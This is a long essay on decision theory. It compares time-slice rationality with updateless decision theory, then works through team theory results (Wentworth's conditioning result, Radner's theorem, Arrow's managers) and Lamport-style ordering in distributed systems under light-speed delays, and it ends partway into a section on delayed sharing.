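All three words refer to the speaker's own standpoint. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares them in order to attack the self-interest theory, on which each person should do what is best for her own life as a whole. As Parfit describes it, the theory makes the difference between persons supremely important and the difference between times in one life unimportant. A moralist can ask why "I" should matter if "now" does not, while a defender of the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on her aims at the time, can ask why "now" should not matter if "I" does. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, adds that compensating for a loss at one moment of a life with a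 gain at another is as problematic as compensating one person for another's loss.

Adams (1989) replies in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that people who find the self-interest theory plausible need no special argument for treating the two relations differently. Parfit himself gives rational importance to pain and none to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. If Adams is right, the analogy alone can't show that a person must care about her whole life or that she may care only about today.

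The philosopher Brian Hedden developed the second use of the analogy into a theory, time-slice rationality (2015). On this theory, what a person should do at a given time depends on her situation at that time, and she has no more duty to agree with her earlier and later selves than with other people. DiGiovanni uses this to argue against updateless decision theory. On DiGiovanni's view, the selves at time 0 and time 1 may share values, but they have different evidence and are different decision-makers. The later self may need to coordinate with the earlier one, as with anyone else, but has no duty to complete the earlier one's plan. If their acts together turn out worse by the values they share, two agents produced that outcome, and neither necessarily chose irrationally.

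DiGiovanni applies this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before looking, the agent wants to be someone who would leave the $1,000. If she can bind her later self, she should, and then she doesn't need updateless decision theory. But merely intending to leave the money doesn't bind her, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to keep it. Once she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. One objection is that she is choosing a policy, and the policy of taking one box earns more. DiGiovanni answers that it earns more only when judged by her prior, which she no longer holds, so the objection assumes what it has to prove. This is fair, but time-slice rationality rests on its own assumption that the agent's present evidence is the right standpoint.

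He also answers a question from Joe Carlsmith about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm if she didn't pay the driver in the city, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her child's life as much as the hitchhiker does, meets them both in the city, and that the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her child is already safe. But the comparison leaves out the fact that the driver predicted what the hitchhiker would do and made no prediction about her mother. If the rescue had depended on a prediction of the mother's act, an updateless mother would burn the money too.

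A reader of DiGiovanni's essay describes an intermediate agent that accepts logical dependence but judges each choice from its present evidence. It takes one box when box B is closed, takes both when it can see the million, and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. It can still cooperate with a distant exact copy if neither has seen anything that settles what the other did. Time-slice rationality therefore threatens agreement between the stages of a life more than agreement between identical programs with identical inputs.

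Tastes, like evidence, can change over time. Callender says that a man who explains that he bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago seems more strange than rational. One can still describe the man's preferences as constant by saying that he always ultimately preferred whichever colour he would like at the time. An updateless agent's fixed utility function needs a preference of this kind if it is to respect new tastes. Callender objects that this makes the requirement of constancy untestable for economists, since any change of mind can be redescribed as the result of a constant, deeper preference.

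### One choice at a time

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends a similar separation between choices with a case from Arif Ahmed. There are two boxes, one visibly empty and one closed. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After you choose but before you look inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

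| Plan | Prediction was "one box" | Prediction was "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the bet comes, you trust the predictor and bet "right". You know this in advance and are confident that the predictor expected you to take one box, so you compare $125 for one box with $25 for two and take one. But the last plan pays $175 in the same column. You therefore knowingly carry out a sequence of choices that pays less than another, and Ahmed counts this against causal decision theory.

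Schwarz is not persuaded. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would also have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. He says that your future acts "should be treated like the acts of another agent". You control only your present choice, so a better combination that you can't bring about is irrelevant. He accepts that this would change if you made both choices together, because you would then control the whole plan.

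This point depends on whether a single deliberation settles both acts, not on whether they are simultaneous. Two distant sites can act at the same moment without either controlling the other. If an agent believes that the prediction depends on its policy and that the predictor is reliable, it values the four plans at about $125, $75, $25 and −$25. It chooses the first and has no reason to depart from it at either stage. The conflict in Ahmed's case therefore comes from holding the prediction fixed while varying the plan, not simply from making two choices in succession.

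### Where time and space part company

An earlier self can constrain a later one by signing a contract, hiding money or, like Strotz, spreading out its salary. The later self can respond only by undoing whatever is still reversible. This gives the earlier self an advantage that doesn't depend on its being right. Agents at spacelike separated sites have no such advantage over each other, because neither can remove the other's options, reward it or punish it before it acts. If their choices fit together, it must be because of something they both received beforehand or reasoning they share.

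Memory creates a second difference, because a person who forgets nothing knows everything she knew yesterday and more. Dai has used this to challenge people who reject UDT because they care only about the real world. He asks why the earlier self should ever want to overrule the later self, who knows more about which world is real. The hitchhiker's earlier self has a reason to do so because the driver's decision depended on a prediction of her later act, and her later self, already safe, no longer needs that prediction to be favourable. The later self knows more about what has happened, but that doesn't make her a better judge of which disposition was good for her to have.

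The puzzle doesn't arise for separated sites, because neither site's information contains the other's. The rule "follow the better informed" therefore doesn't select either site, though it does select the later self within one life. The sites share the information they held before they received separate observations. This makes the case for choosing from the prior stronger for separated sites than for the stages of one life, where choosing from the fullest evidence is a serious alternative. The absent-minded driver resembles the sites because he forgets.

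Memory gives only limited support for treating the stages of a life, but not separated copies, as a unit. Two copies that a machine made from one person this morning share almost all their memories and aims, while a woman of seventy may have much less in common with herself at twenty. The psychological links that might make someone a single agent are therefore sometimes stronger across space than across time.

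Another objection to time-slice rationality is that nothing can decide anything in an instant. Deliberation takes time, so an agent with no later stages would never act, whereas an agent with no distant counterpart could. But deliberation also takes up space, and this doesn't imply that a brain must agree with agents a kilometre away. DiGiovanni can also reasonably explain why people carry out ordinary intentions. Between deciding to stand up and standing up, a person usually learns nothing relevant, so the later stage has no new reason to disagree. His view can let a "slice" last as long as the person's relevant knowledge stays the same.

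### Exploitation

Many economists and philosophers hold that inconsistency is irrational because it exposes an agent to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the agent at the time but together are certain to leave the agent worse off. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter owns a claim to the $100 due on day 10. On day 0, a dealer offers to exchange it for the $150 due on day 11, for a fee of $3. He accepts, since the exchange is worth about $3.40 to him. On day 10, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for $20. He accepts, because he now values $100 today at $25 more than $150 tomorrow. He ends up with the $100 he would have had without trading, but has paid $23 in fees.

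The dealer can do the same to the two branches on the road. Suppose the firm holds a right to project A, and each branch values the projects in dollars. The far branch pays $3 to exchange the right for project B, and the near branch pays $20 to exchange it back. This pump is worse than the one over time because the dealer can drive back to the far branch and repeat it. Nobody can return to day 0, so the discounter can't be pumped again until someone offers him a new pair of rewards.

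Whether anyone has been irrational depends on who has lost. The firm's owner is $23 poorer and ought to reorganise the firm, but each branch manager made a trade she would gladly make again. On the time-slice view, the discounter on day 0 and the discounter on day 10 are like the two managers, and nobody corresponds to the owner. Replying that the person as a whole has lost money assumes the unity that the argument was supposed to establish.

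A discounter who foresees the second trade can also protect himself by refusing the first, without changing his preferences. Callender adds that the dealer has to know when the agent will change his mind and at what prices, and that it may be reasonable to assume one won't meet such a person. He also doubts that being exploitable in principle is a mark of irrationality. To be safe from every set of losing bets, an agent would need to be certain of every logical truth. Someone who gives a probability of one half to 678 × 987 being 669,186 can accept a bet against it. She is bound to lose, because that is the correct product, but her only fault is that she hasn't done the multiplication.

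These replies also weaken a standard argument against circular preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. That argument is a money pump too, and its trades also take time. If each trade involves a different decision-maker, the pump doesn't show that any of them is irrational, and a time-slice theorist has to condemn circular preferences directly, as a fault in what someone wants at a single time. Perhaps that is the right objection to them anyway.

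The argument from loss is harder to dismiss when the values are the same throughout. If the two branches don't discount and both fund A, the firm gets 100 when it could have had 150, and neither manager gets the result she wanted. DiGiovanni answers that neither decision-maker wholly controls the sequence, which is true if each takes the other's choice as given. But if both branches reason the same way from the same information, neither can sensibly expect the other to choose differently, and DiGiovanni's answer is much weaker.

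### Caring about me, here, now

None of this determines what an updateless agent should do if its values are indexical, since its utility function cannot express "my pleasure, now". In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. The first values its own perceptions, as does AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The second is created with a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the individual it is to care about. The third begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

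According to Dai, only an agent with the second design would keep that design after examining it. Agents with the other two designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to change themselves beforehand. But the second design doesn't fit people, because they aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

An example in the discussion of Dai's post shows the problem without Omega. A machine is about to copy an egoist, and one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, its expected pleasure beforehand is 0.5 units from the first option and 1 unit from the second, so it hopes the chooser will pick the second. After the copying, the chooser is still an egoist and takes the 1 unit for itself.

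Dai asks whether we should freeze selfish values or rewind them. Freezing turns present values into a fixed description. If the egoist freezes its values before the copying, the description can cover both copies, and the chooser gives away the 2 units. If the chooser freezes them afterwards, the description covers only itself, and it keeps the 1 unit, which is also consistent. Rewinding undoes the changes that observations have made to an agent's values. Rewinding the third design to before its first observation leaves an agent that isn't selfish at all. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of these outcomes is right, just as it doesn't determine whether the discounter should use its day 0 or day 10 weights.

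One commenter suggests that a person can use a pointer to herself instead of a description, like a number that records where some data sits on a computer's disk. The number still refers to the right data if someone moves the whole computer, but on another computer it refers to something else. The word "me" works the same way when the machine copies the egoist, so a pointer explains how people can be selfish but doesn't remove the conflict.

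Some participants in these debates have concluded that the disagreement over updateless choice is about values, with updateless agents caring about all their copies and causal decision theorists caring only about the one they find themselves to be. Dai accepts that this accounts for much of the theory's strangeness, but he denies that the disagreement is merely verbal. An agent with indexical values would have a reason to get rid of them if it could rewrite itself, and he thinks this needs explaining. The appeal to values fits the visible bomb case, where one possible version of a person suffers so that others avoid a fee, but it doesn't fit the twin programs in the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperate even though each wants money only for itself.

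### Dai's doubts, and loyalty to a past self

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was "even on the right track". He thought this line of work might have been better presented as showing how puzzling decision theory is than as a clear advance. Indexical values came first on his list of unsolved problems. The theory also turns questions about self-locating belief into questions about preference, as Armstrong's coupon prices do, without explaining where those preferences should come from. It assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. Logical counterfactuals still lacked a good definition, and it was unclear how an agent could be updateless about logical facts. Agents might also race to commit before working out what others will do, and games among updateless agents were generally more confusing than games among causal ones.

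Dai was also troubled by populations in which causal agents do better. Suppose nine in ten agents are updateless, nobody can tell which kind another agent is, and random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as the contest against Omega's programs (5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The updateless agents cooperate and average 4.5, while the causal agents defect and average 5.5. Reversing the proportions doesn't give the updateless agents the advantage, because causal agents defect whatever the mix.

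He has not returned to any of the older theories. He has since said that UDT still seems better to him than any other specific approach he knows, although he no longer fully endorses it. He wrote in a 2024 comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that he was in essentially the same position on selfish values as when he first asked whether to freeze or rewind them.

One response is to stop presenting updateless behaviour as a theory of rational choice. The essay that retells the bomb case as a matter of commitment does this, recommending that we resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to. Decision theory can then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" can study how to make our future selves choose otherwise. The person who takes the box with the bomb in it does so out of loyalty to her past self, and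 doesn't have to believe that this is best for her.

This concedes much to Schwarz and DiGiovanni, who can both accept that an agent should bind itself when it can. But it depends entirely on whether the resolution really binds. The essay compares the resolution to telling yourself at night to get up early, which sometimes works, and leaves it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep to it in front of a live bomb. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions. Someone who could still have decided otherwise may suffer the harm of a commitment without ever having had its benefits, because a good predictor would have noticed that she might waver. He adds that in some problems, such as those about whether the agent would exist at all, no earlier self could have made the resolution.

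Dai doesn't want loyalty as his reason either. If his future self follows something like UDT, he expects it to do so because it thinks that is right, not because he once committed it to doing so. Loyalty also covers fewer cases across space than a shared policy does. Copies of one person inherit whatever she resolved before the copying, and can stay loyal to her. But two identical programs that started independently, in places that have never been in contact, have no past self in common, so if they ought to cooperate, the reason must lie in how they are reasoning now.

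## When local updating gives the best joint policy

Comparing whole policies takes a lot of work, and few organisations attempt it. A shop assistant and a warehouse manager, for example, each act on what they know and leave the rest to the other. An agent spread over several sites could work the same way, with each site updating on its own observation and choosing what then looks best. If the sites share one payoff, how well this works depends on whether a site's choice affects the payoff in worlds where it would have seen something else, and on whether the value of its choice depends on what the other sites do.

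### From one sum to separate choices

Take two sites with one prior and one utility function u. In each possible world w, the first site receives an input y and the second receives an input z. The first site follows a rule g and the second follows a rule h. A joint policy is the pair of rules, and its expected utility is

EU(g, h) = Σ P(w) u(g(y), h(z), w),

with the sum taken over all worlds.

Now hold h fixed, and hold g fixed except for the act it prescribes on one particular input, Y. Changing that entry changes what the first site does only in worlds where it receives Y. The terms for all other worlds stay the same, so they can't affect which act is best. The remaining terms are

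Σ P(w) u(a, h(z), w), over the worlds where y = Y,

where a is the act under consideration. This sum equals P(Y) × E[u | Y], the probability of receiving Y times the expected utility conditional on receiving it. Since P(Y) is the same for every act, the best act is the one that maximises E[u | Y].

No change to a single entry can improve the best joint policy, so each site in it maximises expected utility conditional on its own input, given the rules that the others follow. Wentworth (2022) derived this result for any number of decisions in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*. A planner who ranks joint policies by the prior alone, without adopting updating as a principle, ends up with sites that behave as if they had updated.

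Wentworth doesn't assume a prior either. He starts with an agent whose choices are Pareto-optimal across possible worlds, meaning that no alternative would do better in one world without doing worse in another. If the attainable results form a convex set, this agent maximises some weighted sum of its results in the different worlds, and the weights, scaled to add up to one, serve as a prior. The sites can ensure convexity if they may toss a shared coin to choose between joint policies. The weights need not match how often the worlds occur.

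The sites' beliefs need not combine into the beliefs of a single agent. Suppose two friends want to watch a film and can't reach each other beforehand. Each independently has a 0.5 chance of a free moment to check the same streaming service, which has the film with probability 0.6. Each check lowers utility by 1, and finding the film raises it by 10. If both friends check whenever they are free, the expected utility is 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. If only one of them ever checks, it is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 2.5.

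Under the better joint policy, both friends check the same service on a quarter of evenings. If one person made both checks, the second would look like forgetfulness, but each friend is updating correctly. A friend who finds herself free knows there is a 0.5 chance that the other has not checked, so her own check gains 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 on average.

### Where the derivation breaks

One of the two assumptions Wentworth points out in the proof is that no site's act affects what another site observes, as when the sites are spacelike separated. The proof still works without this assumption. If later inputs depend on earlier acts, each act in the best policy still maximises expected utility conditional on its input.

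The other assumption does more work. An act prescribed for Y must make no difference in worlds where the site doesn't receive Y, since otherwise the terms for those worlds don't cancel. Counterfactual mugging and Alice's threat against Bob both violate this. In counterfactual mugging, let a be 1 if the agent would pay on heads and 0 if it would refuse. By the prior, its expected balance is

½(100 − 100a) + ½(100 + 10,000a) = 100 + 4,950a.

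The second term covers the tails worlds, which an updating agent drops, but it still contains a.

The derivation also assumes that each site has its own rule. Two sites that run the same program on the same input share one entry, so changing one site's act also changes the other's. This is true of the absent-minded driver at his two exits. Wentworth says that functional decision theory can handle such cases by letting the rule appear in more than one place in the sum. One then varies the rule in all those places at once, which is no longer updating on a single site's input.

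### One world behind many inputs

Thomas Kwa, who later wrote a longer explanation of the result, asked why it needs several decisions, since a poker player who plans what to do if her opponent raises, calls or folds already has to condition on each possibility. Wentworth replied that with only one decision, the worlds are unnecessary. A new utility function defined directly on acts and inputs, u′(a, Y) = E[u | Y], predicts the same behaviour without referring to anything beyond the input.

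When an agent makes many decisions, there can be more combinations of inputs than possible worlds. Three sites with four possible readings each have 64 combinations of readings. If there are only ten possible worlds, at most ten of those combinations can occur, and it may be simpler to keep track of the worlds. Kwa took this as a reason to think that such an agent would store one shared model of the world. He also noticed a gap in the argument, since the mathematics covers only the agent's behaviour and not what it stores internally. A planner could compute the rules from a model of the world, give each site a table of answers, and discard the model.

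Wentworth also expected that some sets of separate utility functions, one for each decision and its input, couldn't come from any single utility function over worlds, though he had no example. Without a further restriction, this is wrong. One can define the utility of a world as the sum of the values that each site's function assigns to its act and input. This is a valid utility function because every input is a fact about the world, and each site that maximises it chooses the act its own function ranks highest.

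The claim becomes true if an act has the same value whichever site performs it. Suppose copies of one person each choose between two restaurants, and the total utility is the sum of how good their meals are. One copy knows nothing about tonight's food and strictly prefers the first restaurant. Another learns exactly how good both restaurants are tonight and strictly prefers the second whatever it learns. No single prior and measure of quality can fit both preferences, because if the second restaurant is better in every world, it is also better on average. Sharing a world and a payoff therefore constrains the copies only if we specify which acts count as the same.

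### A joint policy that no site can improve

The derivation shows that the best joint policy has a certain property, but other policies can have it too. Suppose two sites receive no useful information and must each choose A or B.

| First site | Second site chooses A | Second site chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

If both sites choose A, neither can do better by changing its own choice, because a mismatch yields nothing. Each maximises expected utility given its information and the other's rule. They get 1, but would get 2 if both chose B. In team theory, the economic study of decision makers who share a payoff, both choosing A is a person-by-person optimum, and both choosing B is the team optimum, the joint policy with the highest expected payoff. Wentworth acknowledges that his result allows such "local optima".

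Better updating can't help here because the sites have nothing to update on. If the first site thinks the second will choose B with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q from B and 1 − q from A, so it should choose B if q is above one third. The payoffs alone don't determine q. If each site expects the other to choose A, both will choose A and both expectations will be correct.

Randomising creates a third person-by-person optimum, in which each site chooses B with probability one third. Both choices then have an expected payoff of 2/3, so neither site has a reason to change, although they would do better if both chose A. The sites also can't move gradually from A to B together without first lowering their payoff. If each chooses B with probability t, the expected payoff is (1 − t)² + 2t², which falls from 1 to 2/3 as t rises to one third and doesn't return to 1 until t is two thirds.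 A site that starts at A and considers only small changes to its policy will therefore keep choosing A.

An agent that compares whole policies finds that they are worth 1, 2 and 0, and chooses the one worth 2, which is B at both sites. The two branches that had to fund the same project were in this position, and so were the ten people who could all say "yea" because each expected the others to.

### Rules for a team, chosen in advance

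Economists began choosing policies for several decision points at once more than half a century before Dai proposed UDT1.1. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) used statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication to study a simple form of organisation. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, defines a team as decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may have different information. He places team theory between individual decision theory and game theory.

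Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the team problem as choosing, "in advance, the rules or decision functions for all agents". A decision function maps what an agent knows to an act, so it is a policy in the updateless sense. The planner uses the prior to rank joint policies. If the world responds only to the acts the members perform, McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 selects the same joint policy as the planner.

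By the conditioning result, the act prescribed to each member in a team optimum also maximises her updated expected payoff, as long as she expects the others to follow their rules. Team theorists therefore did not have to ask whether members should keep to their rules after seeing their information. A planner's view before the observations can conflict with a member's view afterwards only if acts matter in worlds where their inputs don't occur, or if one rule governs several decision points.

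Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, credit Marschak and Radner with two ways of viewing a team, either as a game in which everyone has the same payoff or as one individual with imperfect recall. Detwarasiti and Shachter take the second view. When a firm's cashier acts without knowing what the buyer saw, the firm resembles a person who has forgotten it. But each member of an ordinary team knows which member she is and can have a separate rule, whereas the absent-minded driver must use the same rule at both exits.

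In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource and know only how much of it they have. One unit of the joint product takes one unit of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution. Each unit a manager keeps has a fixed value in another use. Summed across the resources, these per-unit values come to less than 1, the value of a unit of the joint product, since otherwise joint production would never be worth more than the other uses.

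With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the scarcest supply. Arrow shows that when managers lack this information, the best rules have each of them contribute everything they have, up to a ceiling that is the same for all. Suppose there are two managers with independent supplies, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each resource is worth 0.25 per unit elsewhere. Arrow's equation then gives a ceiling of 0.5.

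| Rule for both managers | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Contribute nothing | 0.250 |
| Contribute up to 0.5 | 0.354 |
| Contribute up to 0.75 | 0.344 |
| Contribute the smaller supply, knowing both | 0.417 |

Although Arrow does not discuss it, this team has many inferior person-by-person optima. If one manager contributes nothing, the other's contribution produces nothing and costs 0.25 per unit, so he should contribute nothing too. Likewise, if both managers use the same ceiling c, up to 0.75, neither gains by changing his own. A manager who goes above c wastes the excess, because the other never contributes more than c. Cutting back doesn't help either, because a unit just below c is useful whenever the other manager contributes more, and the probability of that is at least one quarter, enough to cover the unit's cost. Managers who each respond correctly to the other could therefore settle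 at 0, 0.3 or 0.75. To get 0.5, someone has to compare the ceilings as policies for both managers.

### Radner's theorem

In some teams, local reasoning can't get stuck this way. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) circulated as a discussion paper, and its published version appeared in 1962. According to *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015), Radner showed that in a class of static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, a team optimum exists and is the only person-by-person optimum. A team is static if no member's act affects what another observes. A cost function is strictly convex if the average of two different joint acts always has a lower cost than the average of their costs.

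The main step of the proof is short. Take a joint policy that is stationary, which means that, for each member and each input, the expected cost conditional on that input has zero slope in that member's act. With smooth costs and no limits on the acts, every person-by-person optimum is stationary. Compare it with any other joint policy. A smooth convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so in each world

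new cost ≥ old cost + Σ (slope in member i's act) × (change in member i's act),

with the sum taken over members. Now average over worlds. The change in a member's act depends only on that member's input, and the average slope given that input is zero. The whole sum therefore averages to zero, and the new policy costs at least as much as the old one. A joint policy that no member can improve alone is one that nobody can improve at all.

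In a hypothetical example, two pumping stations supply a town, and each observes only its own district's demand. The two demands are independent and each average 6. The cost is the square of the difference between total supply and total demand, plus the square of each station's output. To minimise expected cost, a station that observes demand Y and expects the other to pump m on average should pump (Y + 6 − m)/2.

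Suppose the first station wrongly expects the second to pump 10, and so pumps 1 on average. If the second learns the first's rule and responds, it pumps 5.5 on average. The first then responds with 3.25 and the second with about 4.4, and the averages approach 4, with each response halving the error. From any starting guess, the stations converge on the team optimum, which is the rule "pump half your own demand plus 1". The two sites choosing between A and B never recover from a wrong guess, even if they take turns responding in the same way.

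The theorem requires a function that is smooth and convex if it is to be minimised, or smooth and concave if it is to be maximised. Once the sites in the A/B game can randomise, their expected payoff is smooth but not concave, because it has a valley. Arrow's payoff is concave but has a kink wherever two contributions are equal. When both managers have plenty, their contributions are equal at the shared ceiling, and raising only one contribution does not increase the payoff.

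Radner also imposed a technical condition, local finiteness, which roughly requires that small changes to a policy leave its expected cost finite. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), this condition was too restrictive for some applications, and Krainak and colleagues later relaxed it. The version of the theorem in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) adds that strict convexity makes the team optimum unique. The theorem no longer applies directly if acts can change what others observe. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen devised a problem of this kind that looks simple but is hard to solve.

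When costs or payoffs have kinks, prices can serve some of the purposes that slopes serve in Radner's proof. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) studies teams whose members act at different times and places and whose payoff is concave but need not be smooth. It expresses the limit on a member's information as an equation requiring her act to equal its average conditional on what she knows. It then attaches a price to violating this equation in each world.

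Under their conditions, prices exist that let one find every team optimum by first dropping the information limits. One maximises the payoff, including the prices, over plans that may use complete information, then keeps the maximising plans that satisfy the original limits. A person-by-person optimum that is worse than the team optimum would not be among them. But the prices depend on the whole state of the world and come from solving the whole team's problem, so a member can't use them to find the team optimum from her own information alone.

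All these results assume that every member has the same payoff. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) explains that a person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. The paper then considers members whose own costs differ from the team's, such as shippers who all choose the cheapest route and congest it. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every equilibrium in its model to be a team optimum, and a bound on the distance between the two when the condition fails. Branches that discount by distance are in the less favourable class of members with differing goals, which convexity can't reconcile.

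### Local affineness

Work on UDT1.01, the attempt to make updateless theory practical, examines the environments in which an agent can choose its act for one input without knowing what its policy prescribes for the others. The agent can do this if expected utility is a constant plus a separate contribution from what the policy prescribes for each input (an affine function of the policy). The best policy then consists of the best choice for each input.

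When expected utility is affine, choices can't interact as the pumping stations do, although Radner's theorem allows such interaction. A choice can still have effects in worlds where its input doesn't occur, which the conditioning result rules out. The expected balance in counterfactual mugging, 100 + 4,950a, is affine. The agent can therefore settle its answer to "heads" without considering any other input, as UDT1 does, but it has to calculate the 4,950 from the prior, including the worlds where the coin lands tails.

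Local affineness is a weaker condition. An environment is locally affine if, at every point, the probability of each possible next observation is an affine function of the policy's probabilities of choosing each act. Changing the policy at one decision point then changes the probability of a given observation by the same amount, whatever the policy prescribes elsewhere.

This does not make expected utility affine, because the probability of reaching an outcome multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. In a small game that illustrates the gap, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent's policy chooses to fight. Each step is affine in p, but the expected utility is

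0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The expected reward is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. An agent that treats the monster's preparation as fixed wants to fight more often as long as the monster is prepared less than half the time. Its choice and its expectation agree only at p = 1/2, where its expected reward is 0.5, the same as the safe reward.

If expected utility is a smooth function of the policy, it is almost affine near any given policy. An agent with a reasonable estimate of its own policy can therefore ask, at each decision point, whether choosing some act slightly more often would raise expected utility under the prior, and adjust. In the monster game, this leads it to 1/4. In the A/B game, if both sites expect A, choosing B slightly more often lowers expected utility, so they stay at A. The hope for UDT1.01 is that most bad policies with very many entries can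 be improved by some small change. Radner's conditions guarantee such a change for every policy except the best, but most decision problems don't meet them.

### What each site can decide alone

The first question at the start is whether a site's act matters only in worlds where its input occurs. The second is whether the act's value is separate from what the policy prescribes elsewhere. The two questions are independent, so there are four cases.

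| | Value separate from other choices | Value depends on other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Act matters only where its input occurs | Update and choose the best act (the farmer with a barometer) | Update, given the rules for the other sites (the A/B game) |
| Act matters in other worlds too | Choose this one act by the prior (counterfactual mugging) | Compare whole policies by the prior (Omega's symmetric game) |

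In the first case, local updating is enough. In the A/B case, it is enough only if the sites already expect the right rules from each other, or if Radner's conditions hold and they can adjust to each other until nothing changes. Otherwise they need to fix a joint policy, although each site will still agree with its part of that policy after it updates.

In counterfactual mugging, updating gives the wrong answer as judged by the prior, but the agent can still choose its response to each input separately. Neither method is reliable in Omega's symmetric game, which rewards only an agent that would pay after either result of the coin. If the agent would refuse after one result, paying after the other only loses money, so no single change improves on always refusing. When two sites run the same program on the same input, they share one policy entry, and the agent also has to evaluate that entry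 everywhere it applies.

A joint policy does not have to settle every decision centrally. Arrow's managers have to agree on one number, the ceiling, and each can then decide how much to contribute by looking only at his own supply. The sites in the A/B game need to agree on one letter.

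## What light-speed delays do to a shared policy

The two sites in the A/B game could agree on their letter before they separated, but anything they add later has to be sent from one to the other. Within one building, the delay rarely matters. It matters when a site must act before news can reach it, as with two trading servers whose opportunities last microseconds, or two settlements ten light years apart. Such sites can still share a policy, but the policy can't depend on what is happening everywhere "now", because no site ever has that information.

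### Order without a common present

Programmers know this problem from ordinary bugs, such as one Wentworth describes in *Against Time in Agent Models*. Process 2 reads "foo" from a database. Process 1 then changes the entry to "bar" and writes "bar" to a cache, a copy kept for quick access. Finally, process 2 writes the "foo" it read earlier to the cache. The cache and the database now disagree, although each process did its own steps in the right order.

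The steps of one process have no fixed order relative to the steps of the other. Wentworth concludes that time in any system spread over space is a partial order, in which some events come before others and some pairs have no order. He pictures an agent and its environment as a graph of local computations, with arrows from each computation to those that use its result.

The standard definition comes from Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). One event happened before another if both belong to the same process and the first came earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, so neither can have affected the other. Lamport compares this to special relativity, which orders events by the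 signals that could pass between them. Spacelike separated events are always concurrent, but two events can also be concurrent when light had plenty of time to travel between them, because Lamport's relation counts only the messages that processes actually send.

Under relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two spacelike separated events came first. Borrill (2026), in *Lamport's Arrow of Time*, objects that Lamport nevertheless assumes an order on which all observers agree, but Lamport leaves those pairs unordered. All observers agree on the order of any two events that a message connects, because no message travels faster than light.

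Sites can impose a full order of events by convention. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and stamps every message with its value. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp. An event that happened before another then always has the smaller number, and a fixed ranking of the processes breaks ties. The resulting order depends on the choice of counters. It serves the same purpose as alphabetical order in Dai's game with two copies.

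This matters for a rule as simple as "fund whoever applied first". Suppose one branch sends its application to head office and then writes to a second branch, which applies as soon as it reads the letter. The second application may reach head office first, even though the first branch applied first. Stamps prevent head office from funding the wrong branch, but they also make the sites wait, because a site can't be sure that no earlier application is on its way until it has heard from every other site. If one site goes silent, the others can't proceed.

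For sites that can't wait, the policy has to work with whatever has arrived. Ding, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Nonlocality under Latency Constraints*, define a site's past light cone as the inputs that can reach it before its deadline, including its own. A deterministic strategy for site i is then a function

f_i : H_i → A_i,

where H_i is the set of possible contents of its past light cone and A_i is its set of acts. If d is the distance between two sites and c the speed of light, an act at time t can depend on what the other site observed at time t′ only if t − t′ is at least d/c. This is still a policy in the ordinary sense, with "everything that has arrived" as the observation. A later deadline enlarges the light cones, and with them the set of available policies, so the best attainable result, leaving aside the cost of delay, can only improve.

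### What every site already knows

Suppose every site reports all its observations and actions to the others, and each report takes s steps to arrive. Control theorists call this delayed sharing. At time t, every site knows what all the sites observed and did up to time t − s. Each site also has private data, namely its own observations and actions since then.

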